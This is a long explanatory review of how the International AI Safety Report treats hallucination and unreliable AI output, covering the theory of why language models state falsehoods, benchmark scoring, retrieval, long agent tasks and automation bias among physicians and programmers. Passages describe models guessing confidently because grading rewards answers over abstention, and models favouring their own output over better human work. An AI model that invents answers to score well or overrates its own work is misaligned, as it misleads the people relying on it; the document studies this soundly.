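# Hallucination and unreliable output as a malfunction risk in the International AI Safety Report

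## What the International AI Safety Report claims, and the evidence it cites

The International AI Safety Report is a periodic review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, such as a chatbot that writes, codes and answers questions. It grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal has chaired it from the start. The three versions are the interim report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024); the first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025); and the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Ninety-six experts contributed to the 2025 edition, including a panel of nominees from 30 countries, the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations. The experts wrote it for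 policymakers but recommend no specific policies. The British government helped to run the project but left the content to them.

### Where reliability sits

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., 2025) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into three classes. Malicious use covers deliberate harm, such as voice-cloning fraud or cyberattacks. Systemic risks come from wide deployment rather than from any single system, as when an economy depends on a handful of AI companies. Malfunction risks cover unintended harm from system failures. They include reliability problems, bias, and loss of control, meaning a hypothetical future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. The report counts reliability problems among the harms that are already well established.

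The International AI Safety Report defines reliability as a system's ability to perform its intended function consistently. The best-known reliability failure is hallucination, in which a model presents false or misleading content as fact, such as a court case that never took place. (The 2025 edition also uses the word "confabulation".) A hallucination usually does damage only if somebody acts on it. Over-reliance means acting on a system's output more than its accuracy on the task warrants, while under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring accurate output that would have corrected an error. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. Two remedies are retrieval and abstention. Retrieval supplies a model with documents from a search so that it can base its answer on them and cite them. Abstention is when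 a model declines to answer, for example by saying that it does not know.

### The argument of the 2025 edition

The International AI Safety Report devotes four pages to reliability and attributes failures to two causes. The first is technical, as models invent facts, make basic reasoning errors and use outdated information. These limits would remain even if every user understood them perfectly. The second is misconceptions about what a model can do, which can make an otherwise serviceable model hazardous. The report argues that misconceptions and missing safeguards lead people to rely too much on models and to use them for unsuitable or impossible tasks. The resulting harm may be physical or psychological harm to individuals, or financial, legal and reputational damage to people and organisations.

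The International AI Safety Report claims that early release makes both causes worse, because companies have an incentive to release models and products before anyone has evaluated them adequately. This is plausible, since flaws would reach the public unfixed and nobody, including the seller, could tell users what the product's limits are. But the report cites no source for the claim, in a section with more than thirty references.

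The International AI Safety Report divides the technical failures into three types. Hallucinations include invented precedents in legal briefs and an invented fare policy for bereaved airline passengers. Failures of common-sense reasoning include arithmetic errors and missed causal relationships. Failures of contextual knowledge include inaccurate medical information and outdated accounts of events. These types overlap. A false medical claim could also count as a hallucination, and the 2026 edition classifies it as one.

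Each step in this argument needs evidence. Some of the cited works show that a model made an error, while others address what people wrongly believed about a model or whether anyone was harmed. Few cover more than one of these.

### The bar exam, the lawyers and the airline

The International AI Safety Report follows only its legal example from beginning to end. OpenAI reported in 2023 that its model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top tenth of test takers. According to the report, confidence in this result led some lawyers to adopt the technology, and those who used it without adequate oversight faced professional consequences for its errors.

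The score is disputed. Martínez re-evaluated it in 2024 in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, and according to Bengio, the model did substantially worse under different test-taking settings. It also did worse when compared with examinees who had passed on their first attempt rather than with repeat takers. Repeat takers have already failed at least once, so including many of them in the comparison group raises the model's percentile without any change in its answers. The dispute is about a measurement that encouraged a misconception, and it does not document bad legal advice or direct harm to anyone. Even an undisputed score in the top tenth would have been weak grounds for trusting the model with a legal brief, because answering set exam questions is a different task from citing cases that exist.

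To support its next claim, that the exam score drew lawyers to the tools, the report cites a 2023 magazine essay by Perlman on what ChatGPT implies for legal services. An essay of that kind cannot establish why lawyers adopted the tools, though a survey might. For the professional consequences, the report cites a 2024 order from a federal court in the Eastern District of Texas. The order is the section's strongest evidence of harm, because it shows that false AI output reached a court and that a named attorney was sanctioned over it. The report does not show that this attorney trusted the tool because of an exam score, or had even heard of the score. Each claim in the legal account has a source, but the sources concern different people, and the report itself supplies the causal connection between them.

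The report devotes one line to the airline case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a chatbot cited a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers. It cites a 2024 article by Brand about who bears responsibility when a chatbot misleads a customer, but gives neither the sum at stake nor the outcome. The case is still useful evidence because it fits the two-cause account badly. The model made an error and misled a customer about money, but a passenger who believes an airline's own chatbot about the airline's own fares has not obviously misjudged what AI can do. If anybody over-relied on the system, it was arguably the company that offered it to customers.

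### Programmers who trusted their assistant

Among these examples, only the software study is a controlled experiment with human users. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned people to do security-related programming tasks in Python, JavaScript and C with or without an assistant that ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. After exclusions, 33 participants had the assistant and 14 did not. Both groups could search the web.

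On four of the five scored tasks, people with the assistant wrote secure code less often than those without it. When asked to sign a message with a cryptographic key, 3% of people with the assistant (1 of 33) produced a secure answer, compared with 21% of the others (3 of 14). On a database task, 36% of people with the assistant (12 of 33) left their code open to SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database through an input field, compared with 7% of the others (1 of 14). Results on the C task were mixed. When Perry and colleagues pooled all the tasks and controlled for security training, student status and programming experience, the effect of having the assistant had a p-value of 0.056, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly consistent, but with groups this small its size is quite uncertain.

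Two examples show how the errors got through. In the signing task, the assistant gave one participant code that lacked an import statement. The participant worked out from the error messages which library was missing, wrote tests, saw them pass and submitted the code. It worked, but it used a weak source of randomness, which tests of correctness don't detect. Another participant asked for a function that would open files only inside a permitted folder. The assistant returned one that only checked how the file path began, and certain paths can get around that check.

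The participants' beliefs matter more to the report's argument than the bug counts. On every task, the assisted group rated its answers, on average, as more secure than the control group rated its own. Within the assisted group, people with insecure solutions to the permitted-folder task trusted the AI's security more than people with secure ones, with average ratings of 4.0 and 1.5. One participant remarked, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now." Among the secure answers, 87% involved significant edits to the assistant's output.

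This experiment is therefore the only item here that shows model error and misplaced confidence in the same people at the same time. It doesn't show harm, since the code went to the researchers and never into a product. Two thirds of the participants were undergraduates, and Codex is many generations old; Bengio and the writing group note that models had improved substantially by 2025. The wider literature of the time also reported milder results. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, a review-and-interview study from 2024, discusses the experiment alongside one in which Sandoval and colleagues found only 10% more security bugs among people who wrote C with AI help, which is consistent with the mixed C result above. The 2024 study also mentions a replication in which the share of insecure suggestions fell from about 37% to 27%.

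### Medicine

The report makes a similar point about medicine as about law. It says that models have passed medical exams and that some people have credited them with reliable clinical knowledge, but that closer examination reveals limits. The report cites GPT-4's exam results and a 2023 test of ChatGPT by Kung and colleagues on the USMLE, the American medical licensing exam. As evidence of errors, it cites a 2023 study by Omiye and colleagues, which found that language models repeat race-based medicine, meaning inappropriate assumptions about how patients' bodies differ by race.

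The argument depends on the claim that "real-world use" reveals limitations. The citation for this is *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, a paper by Singhal and colleagues in *Nature*, whose title states the claim that the sentence is meant to qualify. None of these works follows doctors or patients who use a model in practice, or shows a patient coming to harm. They support the claim that models make errors, and they make a misconception easy to imagine, since people readily take an exam pass as proof of competence. The 2026 edition offers somewhat better evidence. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions, and a 2025 article on four real cases of harm from AI in healthcare. The 19% figure is still a count of answers, not of patients harmed.

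### The work behind the two causes

The report's writers rely on one paper, *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), for both causes and for the claim that misconceptions lead to over-reliance. Raji was also in the writing group in 2024 and 2025, which helps to explain the paper's prominence. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* argues that scholars and policymakers worry about AI that works too well or works unfairly, and skip the prior question of whether it works at all.

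To show how often that assumption fails, Raji and colleagues started with a database of more than 800 AI controversies that journalists had helped compile. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology was claimed to be AI or data-driven and its failure had caused the reported harm, then tagged them until they settled on four categories of failure. The first is impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face. The second is engineering failures, which arise in design, implementation or missing safety features. The third is failures after deployment, when conditions change or people use a system in ways nobody planned for. The fourth is communication failures, which are false or inflated claims about what a product can do.

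The harms in these cases are far more serious than any others the 2025 report cites on reliability. Michigan's MIDAS system wrongly flagged over 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud, and one of the people it accused had to file for bankruptcy. Idaho set disability assistance using a formula based on data so poor that its makers had thrown out two thirds of the records. The officials who heard appeals would not overrule the formula, because questioning the result was "beyond my authority and my expertise". Their deference is about as close as the cited evidence comes to showing over-reliance in actual use.

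Hardly any of the paper concerns general-purpose AI. It appeared before ChatGPT, and its cases come mostly from benefits administration, policing, medical tools and other single-purpose systems. The clearest exception is a language model in Google's search engine which, when asked what to do during a seizure, returned a list of what *not* to do. Whether the paper's lessons apply to general-purpose AI is a judgement call. I expect the institutional lessons to carry over better than the technical ones, because problems such as tired appeals officers depend little on which software is in use.

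In the cases Raji and colleagues describe, the false belief usually starts with a seller, although the phrase "user misconception" suggests it starts with the user. Amazon marketed its face recognition product to police with the match threshold at 80% or 85% confidence. After the American Civil Liberties Union used the default setting and got 28 false matches among members of Congress, the company replied that police should set it at 95% or 99%. On over-reliance, Raji and colleagues argue that inflated claims create unearned trust, which hurts the customers who buy because of those claims. They base this argument on examples and did not measure reliance.

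### No rates, and no experiments on reliance

The 2025 section gives no figure for how often unreliable output leads to harm. In the executive summary, Bengio and the writing group concede that there is "limited evidence" on how widespread the different forms of the problem are. The 283 cases cannot be used to calculate a rate, because Raji and colleagues selected cases that had gone wrong. The incident databases that the writers recommend for tracking failures cannot be used for this either, because they collect reported cases without counting how often people used the systems safely.

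The evidence about how people use AI output is even weaker. Much of the argument depends on users over-relying on it, but the section mentions no experiment on automation bias, which researchers had studied for years in aviation and other monitoring work. The closest is the programming study, which the report uses as evidence about code rather than about over-reliance.

### How the three editions differ

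The interim version of May 2024 called this risk "product functionality issues" and defined it entirely in terms of misconception. Bengio et al. wrote that such issues occur when there is confusion or misinformation about what a model can do. They reprinted the four-part table from *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* and used the bar exam story as an example of what happens when people misjudge a model. The version published eight months later renamed the risk "reliability issues", listed technical limits first among the causes, and replaced the older table with one of three failure types, with hallucination at the top. The examples barely changed, but the focus was shifting from people's misconceptions about products to models' errors.

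The 2026 edition goes further in that direction. Bengio and colleagues find that systems have generally become more reliable and hallucinations less likely, but that mistakes remain common on complex tasks and no combination of methods secures the reliability that critical domains require. They drop the two-cause formula and instead stress how hard it is to predict and monitor what a model will do. Their main addition is a discussion of AI agents, systems that take actions over several steps, such as using websites or running code, with little human involvement. People therefore have fewer chances to step in before an agent's error causes harm. When several agents work together, one agent's error can spread to the others, and agents built on the same model may fail in the same way at once. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of such failures in deployed systems is still limited.

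They also narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and no longer list bias among the malfunctions. They discuss automation bias for the first time, citing experiments, but they do so in a different chapter, under human autonomy, as a systemic risk. The reliability section keeps only a passing mention of users' tendency to trust confident-sounding output. A policymaker who reads only that section will learn much more about why systems fail than about why people accept their errors.

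## Why models state falsehoods, and how often

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust a base model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, until its probabilities closely match the text. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant, largely by rewarding answers that people or automated graders prefer. Pretraining cannot supply facts that the text lacks, and post-training often rewards guessing more than saying "I don't know".

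In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the autumn, when the birthday falls.

### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling from patterns in other words, but it can only learn a person's birthday from a text that states it, because nothing in the person's name or career indicates the date. Einstein's birthday appears in thousands of places, while a less famous person's may appear once, in an obituary, or never.

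Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this observation into a lower bound on errors. They used an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing. In a large sample, the share of items that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears only once, then roughly 20% of further birthday questions of the same kind will concern people whose birthday never appeared. For those people, a base model has 365 dates to choose from and no information, but it names a date anyway because text about birthdays usually gives one. The model may still get the facts it saw once right, since they are used only to estimate how many facts it never saw.

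The 2025 version of the bound, which covers questions and abstentions, reads:

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the share of responses that are wrong, and sr is the share of training examples whose question appears just once with an answer. E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. With 100 million examples and an sr of 20%, the two middle terms subtract about 2 percentage points, so the error rate is at least about 18% minus δ. With only 10,000 examples, they subtract about 90 points, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

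A well-calibrated model is like a weather forecaster who is right about 70% of the time when giving a 70% chance of rain. The δ in the formula measures a weak form of calibration by comparing how often the model assigns real text and its own output a probability above one threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small, since a model with a large δ could fit the text better by rescaling its probabilities.

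Kalai and colleagues also prove a more general result. They use a base model as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's error rate when it generates text is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier on an even mix of valid and false statements. This result also covers errors unrelated to rare facts, such as miscounting letters. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models receive words in chunks, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer, 1. Other errors come from falsehoods in the training text, or from questions unlike anything in it.

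The theory is highly idealised. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, the original framework contains no prompts and no independent notion of truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors, but it assumes flawless training data and facts with no pattern. Mistakes in real data should raise error rates, while the partial patterns that real facts often have (a surname is some evidence of nationality) should lower them. The 20% example is therefore best read as an illustration of the mechanism, not a forecast for any product.

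### A model can decline to answer

The bound applies to calibrated base models and does not make hallucination inevitable, despite the title of the 2023 paper. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system imitates human text very poorly, so its δ is large and the bound does not require it to hallucinate.

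The assistants that people use have already lost some calibration. OpenAI's measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Developers could use the same stage of training to make models abstain when they are unsure. Yet models still guess a lot, and Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this to how the field grades them.

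Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so even a wild guess has a better chance of scoring than an abstention. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an abstention may score below a passable answer that contains hallucinations. Developers who tune a model to score higher on these benchmarks therefore train it to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

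Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, while an abstention still scores 0. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which is positive only if p exceeds t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper mistakenly prints 2). A guess with 60% confidence then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model does better to abstain. Under ordinary grading the same guess scores +0.6 on average. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when a dozen leaderboards reward guessing.

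The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the causal claim is less certain. It rests on that arithmetic and a survey of benchmarks, not on an experiment comparing the same model trained under both rules. Leaderboards may also not be the only incentive to guess, since customers may prefer an assistant that always has an answer.

### Accuracy and wrong answers are different measurements

The benchmark that the 2026 edition uses to chart factual accuracy clearly shows the scoring problem. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) made this benchmark, *SimpleQA Verified*, by cutting an OpenAI test of 4,326 short questions to 1,000. They removed wrong answer keys and near-duplicates, including most of 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. A typical question asks for the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. Models answer without search, and an automated grader marks each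 response as right, wrong or not attempted. In the table, wrong answers are attempts minus right answers.

| Model (2025) | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 89% |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 20% |
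| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 28% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5 Mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers, so anyone who had to rely on one of them without checking would be better off with GPT-5 Mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest accuracy and almost never abstains. With a penalty of 3 points per error, every model that Haas and colleagues tested would have scored below zero, and a program that answered "I don't know" to all 1,000 questions would have outscored them all. That comparison is a little unfair, since nobody told the models about a penalty.

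These percentages are useful for comparing models, but they are a poor guide to how often a chatbot misleads people in everyday use. Haas and colleagues wanted a hard test, so where they had a choice they kept questions that leading models had got wrong, and most of the questions concern obscure facts.

Newer results show how much abstention can improve. The AA-Omniscience benchmark from Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for an abstention, which amounts to a threshold of t = 0.5. In November 2025 the best models scored only slightly above zero on a scale from −100 to 100. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 48 and 46. The change in the test cannot explain the rise, because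 the new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, so it was less accurate but wrong about a quarter as often. If each error subtracted 3 points instead of 1 and the answers stayed the same, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2.

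Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate". Like the last column of the table, it is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model does not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%. This does not mean that 4% of its answers are false, and a model that refused every question would score 0%. Still, the 4% rate is strong evidence that a capable model does not have to make up an answer when it lacks one.

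### The medical figure of 19%

The figure of 19% for potentially harmful medical answers that Bengio and colleagues cite comes from *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), a Google paper that the 2025 edition also cited. Singhal and colleagues collected answers to 140 health questions that members of the public might ask. The answers came from Flan-PaLM, a general model, Med-PaLM, a version adapted to medicine, and clinicians. A separate panel of nine clinicians rated the answers without knowing their source, with one rater per answer. The raters estimated the harm each answer could cause, assuming that somebody would act on it.

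| Clinicians' rating of the answers | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially harmful | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Contains inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Omits important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |

The 2026 edition appears to have mistaken an error rate for a harm rate when it gave the figure of 19%. None of the harm ratings here is 19%, and the closest number is the 18.7% of Med-PaLM answers with inappropriate or incorrect content. The harm rating is much higher than 19% for one model and much lower for the other. Both models are also several generations old, so the figure should not be taken to describe chatbots in late 2026.

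The table also shows that adaptation to medicine made Med-PaLM's answers safer and more complete, though slightly more of them contained something wrong. Counting only errors would therefore miss most of the improvement. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the adapted model wrote longer answers, which left out less but had more room for mistakes.

Clinicians' answers also carried some risk. *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* found the same on a small scale when it put real radiation oncology questions to a model and to clinical experts. A reviewer judged 8 of the model's 50 answers harmful (16%), compared with 19 of the experts' 150 (13%). The difference was not statistically significant, but with 50 answers from the model, only a large difference would have been.

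Singhal and colleagues tested abstention on medical exam questions. They asked Flan-PaLM each question 41 times and treated disagreement among its answers as a sign of uncertainty. When they withheld answers to the 45% of questions with the least agreement, accuracy on the rest was 82.5%, compared with 67.6% on the full set. Repeated answers therefore gave usable information about the model's reliability that a single answer didn't.

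However, checking whether repeated answers agree does not catch errors that a model makes consistently. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers per question from a small open model, Qwen3-8B. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions from a medical exam benchmark, and on 100 of those (13.4%) they were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Wang and colleagues then showed models evidence against their unanimous answers. The models changed between 14.0% and 26.5% of their wrong answers, depending on the test, and between 3.3% and 5.5% of their right ones. Presenting counterevidence therefore helps to distinguish wrong answers from right ones, but most of the unanimous errors remained. A larger model would presumably make fewer such errors, but repeated sampling would still miss the ones it made.

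### What retrieval fixes

Retrieval directly addresses the problem of rare facts, because a model that can look up a birthday doesn't need to have learned it. The effect can be very large. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools such as search, so they recommend the benchmark only for testing what a model can recall unaided.

Their questions are a favourable case, though, because each has a short answer that the test's makers had already found on web pages. Legal research is harder, because a lawyer needs to know what a judgment implies for a particular dispute, and a real judgment can still be the wrong authority. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that combine a language model with retrieval from legal databases. The tools hallucinated less than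 GPT-4 did on its own, but still hallucinated in between 17% and 33% of responses. The count included answers that cited a genuine source for something the source did not support. Retrieval makes invented cases rarer, but it still allows this kind of error, which a reader can only catch by opening the source.

Those products have since changed, so the percentages apply only to earlier versions. Newer tests assess whole pieces of legal work. Artificial Analysis's version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark sets 120 tasks across 24 practice areas and checks every finished document against the source material. A document that meets all the other criteria but contains one material hallucination gets no credit. The rule suits legal practice, where one false citation can ruin a brief. But a task can also fail for reasons unrelated to hallucination, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the 2024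 rates have fallen.

Retrieval cannot fix some errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that search does little for miscalculations such as the letter count, and that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing. Retrieval also helps only if the system uses it. The medical system that Wang and colleagues studied retrieves documents only when its sampled answers disagree, so it retrieved nothing in the 100 cases where all eight answers agreed on a wrong answer.

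### Small error rates over long tasks

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks at the result, and over that many steps even a very low error rate can make a mistake likely. If an agent completes each step correctly 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps without a mistake. To raise that chance to 90%, it would need to complete each step correctly about 99.9% of the time.

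The steps in a real task are not independent. An agent that writes code can run it, see that it fails and repair it, in which case the mistake only delays the task. But misreading the instructions at the start can spoil every later step. The calculation is useful mainly for showing how an agent can look nearly flawless on short tests and still fail most long assignments.

The tasks that agents can manage have quickly become longer. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

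METR defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. A 50% success rate is informative about capability, but few people would rely on a professional who failed that often. If failures occurred at a constant rate per hour of work, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 4 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes. These conversions are rough because failures may not occur at a constant rate, but they show that a model with a horizon of more than a day may be dependable only on much shorter tasks.

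For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Many of the weaknesses were failures of judgement rather than false statements. The models settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes a model's review of its own work a doubtful safeguard.

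## Why people accept a system's wrong answers

Psychologists described automation bias long before chatbots existed, in studies of pilots and other people who monitor machines. In the 1990s, Mosier and colleagues defined it as using automated cues in place of careful searching and thinking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, still uses their definition, which includes two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow the system's wrong advice. For example, a lawyer who relies on a chatbot makes an omission error by overlooking a penalty clause that its summary of a contract leaves out, and a commission error by citing a case that it invented.

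Researchers can easily plant wrong advice in an experiment, so trials with language models mostly measure commission errors. Omissions may matter just as much, because a patient who reads an incomplete medical answer has no sign that anything is missing.

### Effort, trust and attention

The simplest explanation for automation bias is that people accept answers to avoid the effort of checking them. They may also believe that the system knows better than they do, and so treat a disagreement as their own mistake. This belief is hard to change because it is often correct.

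Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and gave attention a central role. People monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. The problem is worse when errors are rare, because someone who checks carefully almost never finds one. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, so a pathologist would have had to check about 44 predictions, on average, to find one error.

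A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, described in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found that relying too heavily on clinical decision-support software could lead clinicians to adopt wrong judgements. Expertise only partly protects them. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first 10 suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

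Chatbots may add another cause, since they can state wrong answers as fluently as right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this effect plausible but finds no study that tested it directly. In related work described in *AI Consilium* (2026), Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations from a language model made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were reading, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

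### Trained physicians and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, later published in *NEJM AI*, of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference material. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

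Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), describes a scoring scheme that gives points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps. Physicians with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three cases was about 28 points.

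The result is strong evidence that physicians follow bad advice, but it does not show that AI made them worse than they would have been alone, because no group worked without AI. The gap between the groups combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit the other group got from good advice. If unaided physicians would have scored 70%, even the group with planted errors did better than it would have alone. If they would have scored 80%, the flawed advice harmed that group. The trial is compatible with either. It also can't show whether the training helped, since all participants had received it.

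*AI Consilium* summarises three other trials that did include physicians without AI, and their results are milder. In 2024, Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. A year later, they found that physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. Everett and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI improved diagnosis whether physicians consulted it before or after forming an opinion. Physicians with AI did not score significantly worse on average in any of the three trials. But an average can improve while some physicians abandon right answers, and detecting that requires looking at individual decisions.

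### When physicians changed their minds

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a dermatology assistant they built that uses retrieval and displays the passages it cites. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw CORA's choice and its citations, rated whether each passage supported that choice, and could then change their answer. Accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

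The published counts are enough to reconstruct what happened in every combination of right and wrong answers:

| Physician's first answer | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 473 decisions: 467 stayed right, 6 became wrong | 48 decisions: 31 stayed right, 17 became wrong |
| Wrong | 171 decisions: 110 became right, 61 stayed wrong | 44 decisions: all stayed wrong |

Chanda and colleagues use two measures of reliance, both of which should ideally be 100%. Relative AI reliance is how often physicians who were wrong switched to CORA's answer when it was right, which they did in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%). Relative self-reliance is how often physicians who were right kept their answer when CORA was wrong, which they did in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%). Physicians therefore missed 61 chances to correct an error and gave up 17 right answers when CORA was wrong. The paper counts 23 harmful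 reversals in all. In the other 6, CORA must have agreed with the physician's right answer and the physician switched to a wrong one anyway, which the paper does not explain.

The physicians were clearly not deferring blindly, because they resisted most of the wrong advice. They over-relied and under-relied on CORA at about the same rate, roughly 36% of the time. Missed corrections were more numerous because CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, which gave physicians many more chances to under-rely on it than to over-rely. These counts don't show which kind of error harms patients more.

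Because the physicians all answered alone first, some of the improvement could have come from reconsidering the question. The table suggests that this effect was small, since no physician found the right answer on the second attempt in the 44 cases where both the physician and CORA were wrong. But CORA's wrong answer may have discouraged some of them from looking further, so measuring the effect would require a group that reconsidered without any advice.

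### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Retrieval gives people citations to check, but in this study the citations also made wrong answers more convincing. Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they judged that none of CORA's citations supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought at least one did. Thinking that a citation supported the answer helped them when CORA was right, and their adoption of its advice rose from 34% to 77%.

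Relying on citations was reasonable. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and CORA was right on 92.9% of those where at least two of them saw a supporting citation, compared with 65.8% of the rest. Relying on citations failed when a passage discussed the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. The legal research tools in the Stanford test made the same kind of error.

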